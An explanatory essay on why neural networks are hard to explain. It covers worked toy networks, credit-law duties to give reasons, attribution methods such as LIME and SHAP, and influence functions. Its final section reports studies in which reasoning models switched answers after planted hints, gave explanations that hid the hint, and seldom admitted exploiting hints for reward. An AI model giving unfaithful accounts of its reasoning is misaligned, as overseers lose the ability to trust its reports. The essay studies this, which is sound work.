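# Why AI models are hard to explain

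## What a trained network is and what explaining its decision means

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. These networks recognise faces, rate borrowers and write text, and they make up most of what people now call artificial intelligence. Anyone with a copy of a network can inspect every number in the chain, but the engineers who built it often cannot explain, in terms another person could use, why it gave one answer rather than another. The field that studies this problem is called interpretability or explainable AI. American and European law both give people, in some cases, a right to the reasons for a decision a computer made about them.

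### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose that a bank uses a network with two inputs, yearly income and existing debts, both in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant earns 30,000 and owes 20,000, so the inputs are 3 and 2. The network first computes two intermediate numbers, A and B:

A = max(0, income − debts) = max(0, 3 − 2) = 1

B = max(0, 2 × debts − 0.5 × income − 1) = max(0, 4 − 1.5 − 1) = 1.5

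Here "max(0, …)" means that any negative result becomes zero. The network then combines the two into a score:

score = 2 × A − 1 × B − 1 = 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5

The bank lends when the score is above zero, so this applicant gets no loan. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into an estimated probability of repayment, which is 0.38 for this applicant.

Each unit that computes one such number is a neuron. A and B form one layer, and the score forms the next. The multipliers and added constants are the network's parameters, also called weights. This network has nine of them (three for A, three for B, three for the score), and they stay the same for every applicant. The values of A and B for a particular applicant are activations. One complete calculation from input to output is a forward pass. The cut-off at zero lets the same factor count differently for different people.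 Every extra 1,000 of debt lowers this applicant's score by 0.4, but for someone with the same income who owes only 5,000, it lowers the score by 0.2, because B is zero for that person.

The nine parameters come from training, which starts with arbitrary values and uses a file of past loans whose outcomes the bank knows. Suppose that, during training, the parameters have the values above and the next record is a customer with the same income and debts who repaid in full. The right answer was 1 and the network gave 0.38. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would reduce the error, then moves every parameter a little in that direction. This is called gradient descent. With the usual measure of error, each multiplier in the last layer changes by a step size times the shortfall (1 − 0.38) times the activation that it multiplies. With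 a step size of 0.1, the multiplier of A goes from 2 to 2.06, that of B from −1 to −0.91, and the constant from −1 to −0.94. The six parameters of the first layer also change, by the same rule carried back one layer, but this example holds them fixed to keep the arithmetic short. The same customer would now score −0.24, a probability of 0.44. The program then repeats the process with the next record.

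A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, works the same way. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its last layer computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Take the text "The bank refused the" and suppose only three tokens could follow: "loan" with a score of 3, "mortgage" with 2 and "banana" with −2. Raising e to each score and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass to get the next one. In the first and longest stage of training, the right answer is whichever token came next in a real document. Later stages adjust the parameters to make the model more likely to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer, as Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind recounts in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*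 (2026). Real models have from millions to trillions of parameters.

### What people know about a network and what they do not

A loan officer who wrote a program by hand might have included the rule "refuse if debts exceed half of income". The applicant above would fail that rule too, since 20,000 is more than 15,000. But the officer could explain why the limit is half. Perhaps the bank lost money on loans above that limit, or a regulator set it. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, an interview with Mounk, the writer Robert Wright says of conventional programs that "you understand the whole thing because you can read it". Nobody chose the −0.5 in the formula for B. The training procedure reached it through many small steps that each lowered the error on some past loans, and recorded no reason for it.

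This leaves less unknown than the phrase "black box" suggests. Engineers largely know how training works, because they wrote the procedure. Nguyen points out that mathematics and code completely specify a network and its training, whereas physicists have no such complete specification of a rocket. Researchers can also forecast some results of a training run, such as the final error, before it starts. However, classical theory suggested that bigger networks would do worse on new data and that gradient descent would get stuck in poor solutions. Neither happened, and researchers can still only partly explain why.

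People can also see every number that a network computed on a given input. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies the insides of networks at Northeastern University, says that neuroscientists may need five years to examine a handful of neurons in a mouse. He can look at billions of signals in an artificial network within minutes, but has difficulty making sense of them.

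The hard part is working out what the numbers mean. With nine parameters, a reader can still attempt an interpretation, since A looks like spare income and B like a heavy debt load. But the reader attaches these labels afterwards, and nothing in the training procedure required A or B to match any idea a banker has. An electron has known properties such as mass and spin, and older statistical models used attributes that a person had defined, but deep networks learn their own unnamed features in spaces with very many dimensions. Nguyen calls such networks "structurally transparent" even though their inner workings are hard to understand.

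The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on nearly the same distinction in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet had given her a poor automated credit rating (CDBF, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*). The court held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, it held that a detailed description of every step is not one either. So a printout of the forward pass would not be a sufficient explanation, even though it would be complete.

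It is harder to establish whether human understanding of AI is falling further behind. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL argued in *Science* in 2026 that it is. Their main reason, as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, is that AI systems now help to design other AI systems, in cycles that "can outpace human understanding". They also expect AI agents that communicate with one another to drift away from language people can follow, and they worry that people may lose interest in understanding AI. They do not ask for an account of every parameter, and they think partial understanding is useful if it helps people catch risks early enough to act on them.

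Báo Gia Lai's *Cảnh báo AI đang tiến hóa vượt ngoài tầm hiểu biết* identifies the piece as an editorial, and published accounts of it describe an argument but no measurement of the gap. Horvitz had already written in *A Moment in Time for AI*, in June 2024, that capabilities were emerging faster than understanding of their principles. He also has a point of comparison in his graduate work on Bayesian networks, which he recalls in Masters of Scale's *Flourishing in the age of AI*. In these diagrams of probabilities, every node and arrow had a clear meaning.

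### Why this output rather than which other one?

The question "Why did the bank refuse me?" has several correct answers until the person asking adds a comparison. American credit law shows this. Under the regulation, which a forum thread titled *Reg B adverse action* reproduces, a lender must give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal and may not simply tell them that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, describes two acceptable ways to pick those reasons when a lender scores applicants by points. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below all applicants.

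The two can disagree. Here is an invented case with a pass mark of 60:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 35 |
| Debts | 15 | 28 | 22 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 45 | 61 | 71 |

The applicant's largest gap is on debts (13 points) when compared with applicants who barely passed, but on income (15 points) when compared with all applicants. Both are true of the same refusal by the same scoring system, and the CFPB accepts either method. Philosophers call questions like "Why was this applicant refused?" contrastive because they ask why one thing happened rather than another, and the answer depends on the alternative.

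The same holds for a language model. Suppose that the word "bank" in the sentence above adds 3 points to the scores of "loan" and "mortgage" and nothing to the score of "banana". It then raises the odds of "loan" against "banana" from about 7 to 1 to about 148 to 1. The odds of "loan" against "mortgage" stay at 2.7 to 1, because they depend only on the difference between the two scores. So "because the text mentions a bank" explains why the model favors "loan" over "banana", but not why it favors "loan" over "mortgage".

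What counts as a good explanation also depends on who is asking. The CFPB sets no limit on the number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help an applicant. An engineer looking for a fault might want hundreds. In the Austrian case, the explanation was meant to let the woman contest the decision, and the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested telling her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. The applicant scored by the small network could be told that with debts of 10,000 instead of 20,000, the score would have been 3 and the bank would have lent.

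### Faithful explanations, plausible ones and two tests

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, because people judge it against common sense and can't see the calculation. Nguyen adds that several plausible explanations may fit the same network behaviour, and that researchers propose many of them after the fact without checking them.

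American lenders must give faithful explanations. Under the CFPB commentary, they have to name the factors the system actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how a factor, such as "age of automobile", relates to creditworthiness. If an applicant passes the automated score but a member of staff then rejects the application, the reasons must come from that person's review, even when both stages used the same factors. The European court's ruling is similar. Mondaq reports that if the result Dun & Bradstreet gave the Austrian woman differed from the actual profiling result, the firm must explain the actual one.

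A lender with a points table can look up which factors it scored, but nobody can do this with a large network, so an explanation of the network's decision has to be tested for faithfulness. Nguyen writes that good explanations allow people to generalise and to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and each of these abilities suggests a test.

The prediction test checks whether an explanation lets someone predict the model's output on new inputs. For the small network with its original nine parameters, the explanation "it refuses people who earn less than 40,000" fits our applicant but fails this test. It implies that the network would refuse someone who earns 30,000 and owes nothing, but for that person A is 3, B is 0 and the score is 5, which is a clear approval. A notice that meets the legal standard can also do badly on this test. The CFPB lets a lender write "length of residence"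 without adding whether the period was too short, which is accurate but does little to help the applicant predict other decisions.

A passing score also needs careful interpretation. If a bank approves nine applicants in ten, always guessing "approved" is right 90% of the time, so an explanation has to do better than that. A false explanation can also pass if the new inputs resemble the old ones. Nguyen cites a well-known older finding about image classifiers that were much better at recognising cows on grass than cows on a beach. The false explanation "It recognises the shape of the animal" would have predicted their answers well on any set of farm photographs.

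The intervention test checks for causes by changing the factor cited in an explanation and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If we raise our applicant's income to 40,000 and leave the debts unchanged, the score rises from −0.5 to 2. So low income did make a difference to this refusal, although the general rule about incomes under 40,000 was false. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other, depending on whether it covers one case or all cases.

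Researchers can also intervene inside the network. Forcing B to zero while A stays at 1 gives a score of 1 and an approval, which supports the claim that the refusal ran through B. If the network had a third neuron that held the applicant's age but had a multiplier of zero in the last layer, someone reading the activations would find the age and might suspect that it counted, but changing that neuron's value would not affect the score. Bau, in the Persuasion interview, distinguishes between the information a network contains and the information it uses.

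Any intervention on a network's internal values may force a combination that no real input would produce, and the result then describes a situation that never arises in use. In the small network, anyone can check that A = 1 and B = 0 can occur together, because a person who earns 20,000 and owes 10,000 produces exactly those values. In a network with billions of parameters, usually nobody can tell whether such an input exists.

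## Tracing an output back to the inputs

The most literal way to explain an output is to follow the arithmetic backwards and score how much each input contributed. Researchers call these scores attributions. Anyone with the model's parameters can calculate them exactly, but several exact methods give different scores for the same output, even in networks with only two inputs.

### Two networks with the same answers

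Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either off (0) or on (1). The task is to output 1 if exactly one of them is on, and 0 otherwise. ReLU(z) is the usual name for max(0, z), the cut-off at zero from the bank's network. Network A does the task like this:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2 × h2

Network B does it like this:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

| Inputs (x1, x2) | A's h1 and h2 | A's output | B's two units | B's output |
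|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Both networks always give the correct output. A counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 when the count reaches 2, while B measures how far apart the inputs are.

Now suppose someone asks why the output is 0 when both inputs are on. In A, both units are above zero at (1, 1), so the cut-offs have no effect and the output is (x1 + x2) − 2 × (x1 + x2 − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x1 − x2. Each input contributes −1 and the constant contributes +2, for a total of 0. In B, neither unit is active, so no contribution can be traced back to either input.

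The intervention test gives the same result for both networks. Switching off either input raises the output from 0 to 1, so each input lowers the output by 1 while the other is on, which agrees with the trace of A. But the trace also implies that switching off both inputs would raise the output to 2. The real output is 0, because h2 becomes inactive before both inputs are off and the simplified formula no longer holds.

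A third calculation uses Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the gains of a joint effort. The calculation starts with both inputs off and switches them on one at a time. If x1 goes first, the output rises from 0 to 1, so x1 gets +1. Switching on x2 then returns the output to 0, so x2 gets −1. In the opposite order, x2 gets +1 and x1 gets −1. An input's Shapley value is its average score over the two orders, which is 0 for each input in both networks.

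None of these numbers contains a mistake. They differ because the effect at (1, 1) belongs to the pair of inputs, and each calculation has a different way of charging it to individuals. For on/off inputs, both networks compute exactly

y = x1 + x2 − 2 × x1 × x2

so each input adds 1 by itself and the two together take off 2. Removing one input charges the whole −2 to that input, which gives 1 − 2 = −1. Shapley values split the −2 equally, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. The trace of A gives −1 to each input and puts the remainder in the constant. Arithmetic can't settle which split is right, since that depends on what the person wants to know.

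The formula with the pair in it predicts all four outputs, but it fits A and B equally well, so it doesn't show that A counts and B compares. To tell the networks apart, someone has to either try in-between inputs, such as (0.5, 0.5), where A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, or trace influence between the units inside, which a later section covers.

### The length of a full trace

In a language model, each parameter normally takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. A model with 32 billion parameters therefore does about 64 billion operations per token. A person who checked one operation a second, without breaks, would need about 2,000 years for one token and about a million years for an answer of 500 tokens. This count is rough because it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, and because some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token.

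Attribution methods trace an output back to its inputs by giving each input, such as a word, a pixel or an applicant's income, a single score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, surveyed 105 works and concluded that every such method depends on at least one of five choices: what it means for an input to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow from the reference to the real input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and which quantity to pass back through the layers. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices alongside published scores.

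### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

The gradient is the simplest attribution. It gives the slope of the output S with respect to each input:

score of input i = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

This is the same calculus that training uses, applied to the inputs instead of the parameters, and one backward pass through the network gives all the scores. For the bank's applicant, who earns $30,000 and owes $20,000, the gradient per $10,000 is 2.5 for income and −4 for debts.

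A slope only describes very small changes. Network B has no single slope at (1, 1), because the output rises whether either input increases or decreases. Common software reports a slope of 0 in such cases, which wrongly suggests that small changes have no effect.

Several methods build on the gradient. Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the input's value. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the real input x:

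score of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), network A's slope is +1 for the first half and −1 for the second. These cancel, so each input's score is 0, even though the gradient at the end of the line is −1.

LIME needs no access to a network's inside. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed making many altered copies of an input, for example with some words deleted or some patches of an image greyed out. The program runs the model f on each copy and fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, that imitates f near the original. It looks for the g that minimises

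Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z runs over the copies, π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. The weights in g are the scores. Usually π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ is a width chosen by the user.

This choice can decide the result. Suppose we apply LIME to network A or B at (1, 1), use all four combinations of inputs and leave out the penalty. If a copy with one input off counts half as much as the original and the copy with both off counts a quarter, the best fit is about 0.89 − 0.33 × x1 − 0.33 × x2, which gives each input a score of −0.33. With counts of a tenth and a hundredth, the scores become −0.82, and if all copies count equally, they become 0. The fit is also poor. With scores of −0.33, it gives 0.22 for (1, 1) and 0.89 for (0, 0), but the correct output for both is 0. Ribeiro and colleagues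 warn that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and suggest showing users a measure of the fit. In most applications, LIME can't try every combination, so it samples the copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the scores.

Still, LIME can expose serious faults that a model's accuracy doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted internet posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The program was right on 94% of posts it had not seen in training, but LIME's scores showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

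SHAP applies Shapley values to models with any number of inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define the score of input i as

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, this share is always one half, which gives the averages worked out above.

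Lundberg and Lee showed that only these scores have all three of the following properties. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the expected output when no input is known. An absent input scores zero. If the model changes so that an input's contribution rises or stays the same, whatever the other inputs are, that input's score doesn't fall. Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if its closeness weights are replaced with a particular set of weights. For network A or B, the new weights force the fit to pass exactly through (0, 0) and (1, 1), and both scores become 0.

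An exact calculation needs v for every set of inputs, which means about a million sets for 20 inputs and about 10³⁰ for a text of 100 words. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) points out that the structure of decision trees allows an efficient exact method, but that programs have to approximate the values for deep networks.

It is also unclear what v(S) means, since a network can't run with an input missing. Many programs fill in the missing inputs with values from other people's records, ignoring the known inputs. For the bank, this might combine an income of 30,000 with the debts of someone who earns ten times as much. The alternative is to draw only values that plausibly go with the known ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches generally give different Shapley values unless the inputs are independent.

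The baseline matters even when nothing is missing. The bank's applicant scored −0.5. Here are exact Shapley values for that refusal against three invented people whom the same network would have approved:

| Comparison person | Their score | Applicant's income | Applicant's debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 40,000, owes 10,000 | 5 | −2.25 | −3.25 |
| Earns 60,000, owes 20,000 | 7 | −7.5 | 0 |
| Earns 60,000, owes 30,000 | 3 | −7.5 | +4 |

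Depending on the comparison person, the applicant's debts are the main reason for the refusal, irrelevant to it, or a point in the applicant's favour. This is the same contrastive problem as in the credit rules. In each row the two numbers add up correctly to the gap between the applicant and the comparison person, but if a SHAP chart doesn't name its baseline, readers can't tell which comparison it explains.

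### Scrambled networks and disagreeing methods

Researchers know the correct attribution in small examples but not in large networks, so they have looked for properties that any faithful attribution must have. One is that the attribution should change if the network changes.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps for image classifiers depend on what the network has learned. A saliency map shows each pixel's score as a colour or brightness. The researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. They also randomised each layer on its own. In a separate test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Those networks did no better than chance on new images,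 so a faithful map should look different from the map of a properly trained network.

The gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser map from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, failed both on its own and combined with Grad-CAM. In both cases, the maps stayed almost the same even when the network was entirely random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained network.

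Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random parameters, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost its correlation with the original almost immediately. The outline survived because both methods multiply by the input. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero in any network, so the shape of the object remains visible. Someone judging the maps by eye could therefore accept an explanation of a network that had learned nothing.

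*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. If an image contains one object, any map that outlines the object looks reasonable, so a random network's map may resemble a trained network's map. The paper describes tests on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images. It highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for the trained network differed from its maps for a random one. So a method may fail the original test partly because of the images. Researchers still use the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the saliency maps of a newer type of image classifier change a lot when its parameters are randomized. But passing only shows that a map depends on the parameters, and the map may still misrepresent how the network uses them.

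Another approach is to compare the methods with one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

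Krishna and colleagues then ran LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. For a network that assessed defendants using seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For a network that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the 11 highest-scoring words in the same position. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored patches of the image, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

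Some of this disagreement is harmless. The gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is expected, because a slope measures something different from a slope multiplied by the input's value. Agreement isn't strong evidence of faithfulness either. LIME and SHAP both fit a weighted sum to the outputs for altered copies of the input, so they can make the same error.

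Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations from different methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the methods agree more. That could spare users the choice, but it changes the network instead of explaining the original one, and the methods might still agree on something false.

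### A limit on what the scores can guarantee

People mostly use attributions to answer "what if" questions. A refused applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether its X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that a large class of attribution methods can't guarantee better answers to such questions than guessing.

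The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

For example, models P and Q each take one number as input. P outputs the input itself. Q's output rises by 3 for every unit of input until the input reaches 0.5, then falls by 1 for every unit. Both models output 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so completeness fixes the score at 1 − 0 = 1 for both. The score is the same even though increasing the input from 1 raises P's output and lowers Q's. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently flexible class of models, any score can occur with any behaviour near the input.

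They then treat a user as someone who must decide, from the score alone, which of two behaviours a model has. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of spotting the behaviour in question when the model has it, and specificity the guaranteed chance of correctly ruling it out when the model has the other. For complete and linear methods,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignores the model and answers "yes" 30% of the time already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7.

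These guarantees have to hold for every model in the class, and the methods might work better on trained networks than on P and Q. SHAP works well for linear models, for example. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, took 20 examples, and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at predicting whether the output was sensitive to that input. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

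The networks were small, and the image tests scored single pixels, which rarely matter much by themselves. So SHAP could still give useful answers about patches of a photograph, or at a particular bank. But someone who relies on it for a "what if" question needs separate evidence that it works there. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. In networks A and B, both inputs score zero at (1, 1), yet switching off either one changes the output.

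As a remedy, they suggest running the model many times on changed inputs and observing the outputs. For a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of cases where ten pixels of a watermark affect the output, without false alarms. By their formula, a single pixel would need about five runs, and 20 pixels would need some 200 million if the number keeps growing at that rate. This is the intervention test on a large scale, and it's practical when the user has a specific question about a few inputs.

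### Groups of inputs, retraining and built-in scores

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one score per input fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues relies on flexible models. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves that scores for groups of inputs can succeed. Networks A and B help show why. Two scores can't describe their behaviour, but three can: +1 for each input and −2 for the pair. However, 20 inputs form more than a million groups, so a method has to pick a few of them, and the explanation depends on that choice.

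Correlated inputs cause a different problem when someone retrains a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, examines rankings of inputs by importance across a whole dataset. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as yearly income and the ratio of debts to income, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the second. No single ranking of the two can then be right for both models. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 separately trained models reduced the rate of reversals to below 1%, but left some inputs tied in the ranking.

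They argue that a lender's notice to a refused applicant can therefore depend on chance. That is true, but the chance may come from the model rather than the explanation. If two models use different inputs, faithful explanations of them should differ too. The average over 25 models describes what the data support, which is useful to a scientist, but the applicant needs to know why the lender's own model led to the refusal, and American credit rules require the lender to give those reasons.

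Other researchers want networks that produce their own attributions. In *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026), Lobet and Chiaromonte argue that SHAP and LIME look for scores that most networks never compute, so whatever they find is a rationalisation. Their alternative, PiNets, computes a coefficient π for each input and then forms the output directly from these:

output = a + Σ πᵢ(x) × xᵢ

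The scores are faithful in that they're the numbers the network added up, but they aren't necessarily informative. At (1, 1), a PiNet could produce the correct output of 0 with a = 0 and coefficients of 5 and −5, or 0 and 0, or any other pair that cancels out. Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge this problem and test for it with artificial images of shapes, where they know which pixels matter. A simple version of PiNets classified the images accurately, but its scores were hardly better than chance at identifying the relevant pixels. Versions with a more suitable design beat Grad-CAM at first, but after the researchers tuned cut-off levels for both methods, PiNets needed additional training techniques to match it. The best results came from training that also showed the network which pixels were relevant, but few real datasets include that information. The coefficients still come from an ordinary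 neural network, so the scores don't explain why the network produced those values.

### Tracing back to training examples

All these methods treat the parameters as given. But the parameters came from training data, so one can also ask which training examples are responsible for an output. The direct way to find out is to remove an example, train the model again and compare the outputs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

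change in the output when example z is removed ≈ ∇f(x) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) describes how the error on example z changes with each parameter, and ∇f(x) does the same for the output on the current input x. H is a table of how the slope of the total training error along each parameter changes when any parameter changes. It measures how sharply the error on the rest of the data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

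To see how the formula works, suppose a model has one parameter, w, and predicts delivery times by multiplying the distance by w. The training data are three deliveries: 1 km in 5 minutes, 1 km in 15 minutes and 2 km in 20 minutes. The value of w that minimises the squared error is 10 minutes per km, so the model predicts 30 minutes for a 3 km delivery. With half the squared error as L, the three factors for the effect of removing the 15-minute delivery are 3, 1/6 and −5. Their product is −2.5, so the estimated prediction without that delivery is 27.5 minutes. Actual retraining gives w = 9 and a prediction of 27 minutes. The estimate is close but not exact, because the formula treats the removal as a tiny change when it takes away a third of the training data.

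The 2 km delivery has an influence of zero because the model already fits it perfectly, so removing it leaves w at 10. But it affects how far w falls when the 15-minute delivery is removed. Removing only the 15-minute delivery lowers w to 9, while removing both lowers it to 5. The scores measure one removal at a time, so they don't capture such joint effects, just as scores for single inputs don't capture the effect of the pair in networks A and B. The same problem occurs with repeated material. If a language model's training data contain a sentence a thousand times, removing one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy gets a score near zero even if the model could not reproduce the sentence with all the copies removed.

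For a model with 32 billion parameters, H would have about 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, so programs have to use simplified versions. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point of lowest error. Training of large networks usually stops before that, and a second run could end at different parameters with similar accuracy. The only full check is to retrain without the example, which takes about as much computation as the original training.

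Within these limits, influence scores can help an engineer find a mislabelled record behind an odd prediction, or tell whether an answer depends heavily on a few documents or slightly on very many. They can't replace an account of the forward pass. A network computes its answer from only its parameters and the current input, and a list of influential documents doesn't show which calculation produced the answer.

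## Asking the model for its reasons

People who want to know why a chatbot gave an answer usually ask it. The model writes its explanation the way it writes everything else, by predicting one token at a time. If someone asks why it continued "The bank refused the" with "loan", that question and the earlier text become the new input. The model might then write "because banks often turn down loans", which is what a person would probably say. The human raters whose preferences shaped its training couldn't see the computation that produced an answer, so they couldn't reward explanations for matching it.

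A language model's explanation can still be faithful, because the model reuses some of the activations it computed for earlier tokens, and these may contain traces of the original calculation. But it can also produce a plausible explanation without using those traces. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 digit by digit, although it had partly used another method.

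Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call models trained to write long ones reasoning models. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, a chain of thought can influence the answer, because it is part of the input the model uses to compute it. But the original question is part of that input too, so something in the question can affect the answer directly without the written steps mentioning it.

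### The hint experiment

Researchers test for this by planting a cause that they know about. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 reasoning models, most of them small enough or open enough for outsiders to study. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, say D. The hint might mention that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
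3. Keep the case only if the answer switches to D.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The third step is needed because a model that ignored the hint has no influence to report. Young found 10,276 cases, across five kinds of written hint, in which a model switched its answer. Another language model, acting as judge, found that the answering model had acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%.

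In the remaining cases, the chain of thought can look like an ordinary solution. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training method to make reasoning more faithful, gives an example from a model trained with a different method. The model had to work out 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625 and, without a hint, correctly answered 0.234375. When the prompt contained a false answer key, it set up the same multiplication but wrote 0.24609375, the number in the key.

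Turpin and colleagues published an early version of the experiment in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They rearranged the options in a prompt so that the right one was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, the models then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasons that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

Those were not reasoning models. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long explanation is not more likely to be faithful. Chen and colleagues also tried further training that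 rewarded correct answers. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), this made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the gains soon levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for a higher score, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

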